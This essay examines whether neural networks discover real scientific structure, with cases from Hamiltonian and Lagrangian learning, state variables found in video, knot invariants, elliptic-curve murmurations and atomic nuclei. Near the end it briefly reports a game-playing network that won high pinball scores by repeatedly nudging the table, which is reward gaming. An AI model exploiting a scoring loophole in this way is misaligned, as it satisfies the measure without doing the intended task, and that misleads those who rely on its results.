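For each physical system, a small network takes a position $x$ and a velocity $y$ and outputs a single number $S$. A final layer, shared by all systems, predicts the acceleration from $S$ and its derivatives. The layer starts with four quantities: $x$, $y$ and the first derivatives $S_x$ and $S_y$. It can use each one alone or multiply it by one or two factors from a list of six, which are the second derivatives $S_{xx}$, $S_{yy}$ and $S_{xy}$ and their inverses. This gives $4 + 4 \times 6 + 4 \times 6 \times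 6 = 172$ terms $t_i$, and training sets a weight for each:

$$\dot y \approx \sum_{i=1}^{172} w_i t_i$$

For a mass on a spring, the acceleration $\dot y = -x$ can be written with one term, $-S_x$, where $S$ is the energy $\tfrac12x^2 + \tfrac12y^2$. The network predicted the motion well, but about 42 of its weights remained significant, although training penalised unnecessary ones. Most of the 42 terms were different ways of writing the same theory, because the second derivatives of this $S$ are constant. The terms $S_x$, $S_{xx}x$ and $S_{yy}^{-1}x$ all equal $x$, so any mixture of them whose weights add up to −1 gives the right acceleration.

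Fu and colleagues then added a pendulum, a body moving under gravity, and a spring moving at close to the speed of light. In one network they examined closely, the number of significant terms for the original spring fell from 20 to 6. Most of the surviving terms contained $x$, probably because training had started with the spring. When they started with harder systems, terms containing $S_x$ and $y$ became more important. The order in which people presented the systems therefore affected the theory.

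The researchers trained 50 networks on the same system, each with a different random seed. The weights varied widely. But when the researchers reduced each network's 172 terms to the one combination that varied most, these combinations were strongly correlated between networks. From this, they concluded that the networks had learned the same theory. However, they report that for the simple systems this combination corresponds mainly to the true acceleration. All accurate networks must agree on the acceleration, whatever their theory, so the correlation is weak evidence of a shared theory.

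The comparison with known theories is more informative. Fu and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 seeds on a growing series of six systems and approximated each learned $S$ by $c_1T + c_2V$, where $T$ is the kinetic and $V$ the potential energy. They counted $S$ as Hamiltonian if $c_1$ and $c_2$ had the same sign and as Lagrangian if they had opposite signs. With only the spring or the pendulum, over 90% of the networks were Hamiltonian. Once the gravity problem was added, the networks shifted towards the Lagrangian.

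This test has only two outcomes, so it could not have revealed a third theory. In a second test, Fu and colleagues checked how well combinations of the learned terms matched each theory's formula for the acceleration. For a double pendulum, the $R^2$ was 0.97 for the Lagrangian and 0.73 for the Hamiltonian. For the fast spring, the scores were 0.9999 and 0.9995, which hardly separate the theories. Two terms picked at random usually gave a negative $R^2$, so a good match was not guaranteed.

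Fu and colleagues conclude that the Lagrangian is "all you need", but they had fixed several things in advance that favour this result:

- Coordinates: the data contain velocities, and Hamilton's equations need momenta. At 0.6 times the speed of light, an object of mass 1 has a momentum of 0.75, in units where light has speed 1. Fu and colleagues therefore say that the shift to the Lagrangian is not very surprising. But this does not explain why it begins with the gravity problem, where velocity and momentum are equal.
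- A single number $S$: for motion along a line, this restricts very little. With the rule $\dot y = -S_x$, some $S$ fits any smooth acceleration, even with friction. For $\dot y = -x - 0.1y$, it is $\tfrac12x^2 + 0.1xy$. So finding a suitable $S$ doesn't show that anything is conserved.
- The list of terms: the Lagrangian rule is $\dot y = S_{yy}^{-1}(S_x - S_{xy}\,y)$, and both of its terms are among the 172. If Fu and colleagues had left out the inverses, no network could have learned this rule in general.

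The 1,000 networks shared all of these choices and differed only in their random seeds. Their agreement shows that the shift doesn't depend on a lucky choice of seed, but not that someone who chose other coordinates or another list of terms would also get a Lagrangian. Fu and colleagues suggest letting the networks learn their own coordinates and varying the architecture, which would be a much better test.

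### Agreement that would be hard to explain away

Agreement between networks is strong evidence of discovery only if shared human choices would probably not have produced it anyway. Suppose networks would agree 95% of the time if they had found the same structure in the world, and 90% of the time if they merely had the same design. Agreement would multiply the odds of discovery by only $0.95/0.90 \approx 1.06$. If the shared design would lead to agreement only 5% of the time, agreement would multiply the odds by 19.

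The physicist Jean Perrin made an argument of the second kind for the existence of atoms in 1913. He compared about a dozen estimates of the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, from phenomena as different as the jiggling of small grains in water, radioactivity and the blue of the sky. All the estimates were between about 6 and $7.5 \times 10^{23}$. A mistake in the theory of the sky's colour would not have affected the estimate from radioactivity, so a shared error was an unlikely explanation for the agreement.

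For planetary orbits, an equivalent test would be to train one network on angles seen from Earth, another on radar distances and a third on the positions of moons. The networks should also differ in objective and architecture, and at least one learner should not be a neural network. Researchers would have to choose the measure of agreement before seeing the results and calibrate it against shuffled data.

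Researchers would also need two controls. Untrained networks should agree much less than trained ones, and networks trained on a world with different laws should agree on a different structure. The arithmetic networks come close to passing the second control, because the order of the numbers around the circle changed when researchers replaced addition with multiplication. For orbits, researchers could replace gravity with a spring force in the simulation and check whether the shared structure changes.

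## Learned structure that has no human name

Finding a quantity that has no name yet in a network would seem to be better evidence of discovery than finding a textbook quantity, because nobody could have deliberately built it in. But it would also be harder to recognise. Researchers identified SciNet's heliocentric angles and the Othello board by comparing activations with something they already had in mind, and without such a comparison, a new quantity may look no different from noise.

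### Counting variables in a video

One way around this is to count the quantities before trying to name them. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, did this with videos of nine moving systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and a fire. The state of a rigid double pendulum consists of four numbers, the angle and angular velocity of each arm. A single video frame consists of 49,152 numbers. The method gets from one to the other in three steps:

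1. Train a network to predict the next two frames from the last two, passing the information through a list of latent variables that is much longer than four.
2. Estimate how many dimensions these lists really fill.
3. Train an autoencoder on the lists with exactly that many latent variables, which Chen and colleagues call neural state variables.

The second step counts neighbours. If points fill a $d$-dimensional shape evenly, the number of points within a small distance $r$ of any point grows as $r^d$. Doubling the distance gives 4 times as many neighbours on a surface and 16 times as many in four dimensions. In the paper's *Appendix*, Chen, Huang and colleagues list their estimates of $d$ for six systems whose true value they know. Four of these systems are in the table, and the estimates for the other two are close to the correct value of 2.

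| System | True number | Estimate | Nearest whole number | Nearest even number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2.05 | 2 | 2 |
| Rigid double pendulum | 4 | 4.71 | 5 | 4 |
| Swing stick (two linked rods) | 4 | 4.89 | 5 | 4 |
| Elastic double pendulum | 6 | 5.34 | 5 | 6 |

Chen and colleagues round their estimate of the number of variables to the nearest even number, because positions and velocities come in pairs. Rounding to the nearest whole number would have given the wrong answer for three of the six systems. The abstract says that the method works "without any prior knowledge of the underlying physics", but the rounding rule relies on knowledge of mechanics. The rule can also fail, since a follow-up, *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024), describes the flow behind a cylinder with three variables.

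Other human choices affect the count. A single frame doesn't show how fast the arms are moving, so a network that received one frame at a time could have found only the two angles. Four other estimators gave between 3.33 and 5.00 for the double pendulum, and Chen and colleagues preferred the estimator that did best across systems with known answers. For the lava lamp and the fire, the method returned 8 and 24 variables, and nobody knows the correct numbers.

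### The same number, different variables

As with SciNet, the count doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. Suppose someone replaces the four numbers with four smooth functions of them, from which the originals can be smoothly recovered. This stretches small neighbourhoods, but doubling the distance still gives 16 times as many neighbours. The variables themselves do depend on the choice of coordinates. According to Columbia Engineering (2022), the university's own account of the work, the program found the same number of variables every time it was restarted, but the variables were different each time.

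For the double pendulum, two of the four variables loosely matched the angles of the arms. The researchers compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations, but nothing matched well. Columbia Engineering concludes that there are "alternative ways to describe the universe". This is true in the sense that different variables can describe the same state, just as Fahrenheit and Celsius can describe the same temperature. We should expect unfamiliar variables here because of the identifiability problem. If one latent variable is the angle $\theta$ and another is $\omega + \theta^2$, where $\omega$ is the angular velocity, the second matches no textbook quantity, but the pair contains the same information as $\theta$ and $\omega$.

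Chen and colleagues also trained a small network to calculate the angles and angular velocities from all four variables together. Its errors were about 10 degrees for the angles, and 88 and 127 degrees per second for the angular velocities. The four variables therefore contain at least a rough version of the usual description, and the result does not require new physics. The large velocity errors suggest that some information was lost, so the two unidentified variables may be partly noise.

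How orderly the learned variables look depends on the constraints designers set in training. In *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos*, variables trained to change smoothly followed smooth paths, while those trained without this constraint represented the same systems in a highly disorganised way.

### A new quantity for knots

Mathematicians can define an unnamed pattern and then try to prove something about it. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), Davies, Veličković and colleagues looked for a link between algebraic and geometric invariants of knots. An invariant is a quantity that stays the same however one bends the knotted loop without cutting it. The signature $\sigma$ is an algebraic invariant. Geometric invariants, such as volume, come from the natural curved shape of the space around most knots.

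The mathematicians suspected that a knot's geometry was related to its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from about a dozen geometric invariants, using a large collection of knots. It was right for about 78% of knots outside its training data, far more than guessing would achieve, so some relation had to exist. They then measured how strongly each input affected the prediction. Three had the most effect, and a network given only those three did about as well. All three describe the shape of a tube around the knot. One is the length $\lambda$ of a step along the tube, and the other two are the real and imaginary parts of a complex number $\mu$ that describes a step around it.

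The network had no formula to offer. The mathematicians combined the three numbers into a new invariant, the natural slope:

$$\text{slope}(K) = \operatorname{Re}(\lambda/\mu)$$

If $\lambda = 10$ and $\mu = 0.8 + 0.6i$, then $\lambda/\mu = 8 - 6i$ and the slope is 8. They conjectured that the slope is roughly twice the signature, which would be about 4 here, with an error limited by the knot's volume. Large samples of knots supported this. But the mathematicians then managed to construct knots that violated it, and they proved a corrected version:

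$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| \le c\,\frac{\operatorname{vol}(K)}{\operatorname{inj}(K)^3}$$

Here $c$ is a constant, and $\operatorname{inj}(K)$ is small when the space around the knot contains very short closed loops. The first conjecture partly reflected which knots people had sampled. The theorem covers every knot with this kind of geometry, so it doesn't depend on the sample or the network. The slope had no name before, but it combines quantities that already had names, and the network could only have picked out inputs that someone had supplied.

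### Waves in elliptic curves

Murmurations, a pattern in elliptic curves, were more of a surprise. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as $y^2 = x^3 - x$. For each prime $p$, mathematicians count the pairs $(x, y)$ that solve the equation modulo $p$ and subtract the count from $p$ to get $a_p$. Modulo 5, this equation has 7 solutions, so $a_5 = 5 - 7 = -2$. The rank of a curve is the number of independent solutions in fractions needed to generate all the others, apart from a finite set. It is usually much harder to find than the $a_p$.

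*Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height* (2026) traces the discovery to attempts to predict a curve's rank from a list of $a_p$ by machine learning. This worked surprisingly well, so He, Lee, Oliver and Pozdnyakov looked for what in the numbers indicated the rank. They grouped curves by rank and by conductor, a whole number that measures a curve's complexity, then averaged $a_p$ over each group and plotted the averages against $p$. The averages rose and fell in waves, and the waves for ranks 0 and 1 were roughly mirror images. These patterns are called murmurations, after the shifting shapes of flocks of starlings.

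People supplied the $a_p$, the known ranks, the grouping and the averages. The unexpected success of machine learning showed them that there was something to look for. Nobody had to extract the waves from a trained model, and anyone with a table of elliptic curves can now plot them without such a model.

The choice of the conductor matters, but an accident of one batch of curves would be unlikely to scale as the waves do. *Murmurations and ratios conjectures* (2024) characterises murmurations as looking the same when the primes and the conductors are scaled together. For example, curves with conductors twice as large show the same wave at primes twice as large.

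Similar waves appear in other families of mathematical objects. *Variations on murmurations* (Martin, 2025) credits Andrew Sutherland's extensive computations with showing this, and Nina Zubrilina with a proof for a large class of modular forms, which are functions closely related to elliptic curves. Proofs came first for such families because mathematicians have exact formulas for their averages, as *Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height* (2025) explains. For elliptic curves themselves, Alex Cowan proved a version that depends on unproved conjectures. *Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height* says that nobody has yet proved an explicit formula for the waves in the original setting. It also notes that some work orders curves by height, the size of the numbers in their equations, to make the averages calculable. This ordering changes the pattern being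 explained.

### A helix of atomic nuclei

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, looked inside the network itself. They trained networks on measured properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei. As in modular addition, the inputs were arbitrary labels, one for the number of protons $Z$ and one for the number of neutrons $N$. One of the main outputs was the binding energy, the energy it takes to pull a nucleus apart. Physicists have had a fairly accurate formula for it since 1935. With $A = N + Z$, it is

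$$E = a_V A - a_S A^{2/3} - a_C\frac{Z^2 - Z}{A^{1/3}} - a_A\frac{(N-Z)^2}{A} + \delta.$$

The four coefficients are fitted to measurements, and $\delta$ depends on whether $N$ and $Z$ are even or odd.

When Kitouni and colleagues reduced the embeddings to the three directions in which they vary most, the numbers lay in order along a helix. When they stretched the helix, the predictions shifted by a constant, which they compare to the first term of the formula. When they widened it, the curves in the predictions sharpened, which they link to the term with $(N-Z)^2$. A network trained on values from the formula, rather than on measurements, produced a similar spiral, so the helix gives no sign of physics that the formula lacks.

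The helix could also come from the analysis. Kitouni and colleagues warn that this way of reducing dimensions can produce "phantom oscillations", waves that aren't in the data, for example when the data vary smoothly along a line. They reply that a few of the directions it finds are enough to preserve most of the network's accuracy. That shows the directions matter, but it would be true whatever shape the points formed in them, so the experiments that changed the helix are better evidence for it.

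Kitouni and colleagues also compared features from a later layer with known terms in nuclear theory. They chose nuclear physics partly because decades of theory provide something close to a ground truth. Researchers can use that theory to check a feature that resembles a known term, but not one that resembles none. An unmatched feature might still be the most valuable one, since present theories leave several nuclear phenomena unexplained. One could test it by subtracting the formula's predictions from the measured energies and seeing whether the feature predicts the remainder for nuclei not used in training.

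Researchers have had more luck finding new values for familiar quantities, where the physics is new but people have supplied all the categories. In *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas* (2025), Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues tracked charged dust particles floating in an ionised gas. Their network modelled each particle's motion in terms of forces, but did not require the forces between two particles to be equal and opposite, since the surrounding gas can make them unequal. The learned forces fitted the motion with an $R^2$ above 0.99. The particles' charges, and the distance over which their forces fade, differed greatly from what theorists usually assume. As a check, the researchers calculated the particles' masses in two independent ways, and the results agreed.

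### Clever Hans and Actually Smart Hans

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, argues that neural networks have functional concept proxies rather than concepts. A proxy plays the same causal role as a concept in some range of tasks, but not outside it. One image generator, for example, had units for trees, and when researchers switched them off, the trees disappeared from its pictures. But the generator also had units that produced greyish-violet smudges. A person would never learn to associate such smudges with bedrooms, so Boge concludes that the network had learned which pixels occur together and had no concept of a bed.

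Boge's main scientific example comes from particle physics. Chang and colleagues trained a network to recognise collisions that involve a hypothetical new particle. They then reweighted the data so that the particle's mass, which physicists calculate from the collision's products, no longer carried any information. In the simpler of two cases, the network then did no better than guessing, so it had relied on information about mass even though mass was not one of its inputs. But Boge and de Regt point out in *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics* that the reweighting changed plots of other quantities only slightly. Physicists without the concept of mass might not have noticed that anything was missing, and would not have thought of this experiment.

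Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof but was responding to unconscious cues from people. Engineers use the name for networks that succeed through features that work only in training and testing. Boge worries about the opposite case, an "Actually Smart Hans", which succeeds through features that hold across the data and are useful for prediction but that people have no concept for. The double pendulum supports this worry, since the researchers couldn't identify two of the variables even though they knew the physics completely.

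There is some evidence that networks use features that have no human name. A change too small for people to notice can make a network classify a picture of a panda as a gibbon. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which the only useful features were fragile ones that such small changes can alter. Boge and de Regt report that a network trained on it still did very well on ordinary test pictures. The fragile features therefore carry real information about what is in the pictures. But test pictures usually come from the same collection as the training pictures, so this information could still reflect how people gathered the pictures.

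### Whether such a find gives understanding

Even a genuine feature may not help scientists understand anything. Boge and de Regt use a criterion that de Regt developed from the history of physics. Under this criterion, scientists understand a phenomenon if they can explain it with a theory they find intelligible and the explanation is consistent and fits the evidence. One sign that a theory is intelligible is that scientists can see its characteristic consequences without an exact calculation. For instance, a physicist can see from Newton's law of gravitation that a planet farther from the Sun is pulled less strongly.

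A trained network doesn't provide such a theory. Its weights don't represent parts of the system under study, and Boge and de Regt argue that both what the network has learned and how it works can be unclear. In their view, a successful prediction made through an unnamed feature would therefore be a discovery without understanding.

The criterion seems right, but this situation need not be permanent, because intelligibility depends on scientists' skills and background knowledge, which change. Murmurations, for example, began as an unexplained success at predicting ranks, and mathematicians can now calculate the waves for several families.

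### Telling a feature from an artefact

A more basic objection is that an unnamed feature may not belong to the domain. Boge cites the philosopher Cameron Buckner, who distinguishes artefacts from real patterns in the data that only non-human processing can detect. Someone who can't name a feature can't tell by looking at it whether it is an artefact or a real pattern.

Boge and de Regt describe a network that seemed able to detect unfamiliar physics. Physicists trained an autoencoder to rebuild images of ordinary particle jets, which are sprays of particles from a collision, and treated any jet it rebuilt badly as an anomaly. This method picked out jets from top quarks, even when up to 10% of the training images were top jets. Another team then trained the autoencoder on top jets and tested whether it could detect ordinary ones. It did "worse than picking anomalies randomly". Top jets produce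 more complicated images, so the autoencoder had probably learned only to rebuild simple images well, and its errors reflected how complicated an image was rather than how unfamiliar.

The swap is a transfer test, which checks whether a feature still works when the data come from somewhere else. Clever Hans failed such a test when the person asking didn't know the answer. In one study that Boge discusses, a network got very high scores in a pinball video game by repeatedly nudging the table. It would probably fail on a real pinball machine, which is built to stop the game after a few strong nudges.

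A causal intervention can show that a network uses a feature, but not that the feature comes from the domain. Switching off the smudge units removes the smudges, and preventing the pinball network from nudging would surely lower its score, so both features pass this test. Interventions do help rule out patterns that exist only in the analysis, such as phantom oscillations.

New predictions are the hardest test to pass by accident, provided researchers state them before checking the results. The waves in elliptic curves pass this test because the same shape appears at larger conductors and related waves appear in other families. The first conjecture about knots failed when mathematicians tested it on knots outside their samples.

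Researchers don't need to name a network's learned variables to test whether those variables describe a physical system. They could film the same swings of a double pendulum with two cameras, from different angles and in different light, and train a separate network on each film. If one network's variables can be calculated from the other's, both sets describe the pendulum. A variable that tracked the lighting in one film would have no counterpart in the other.
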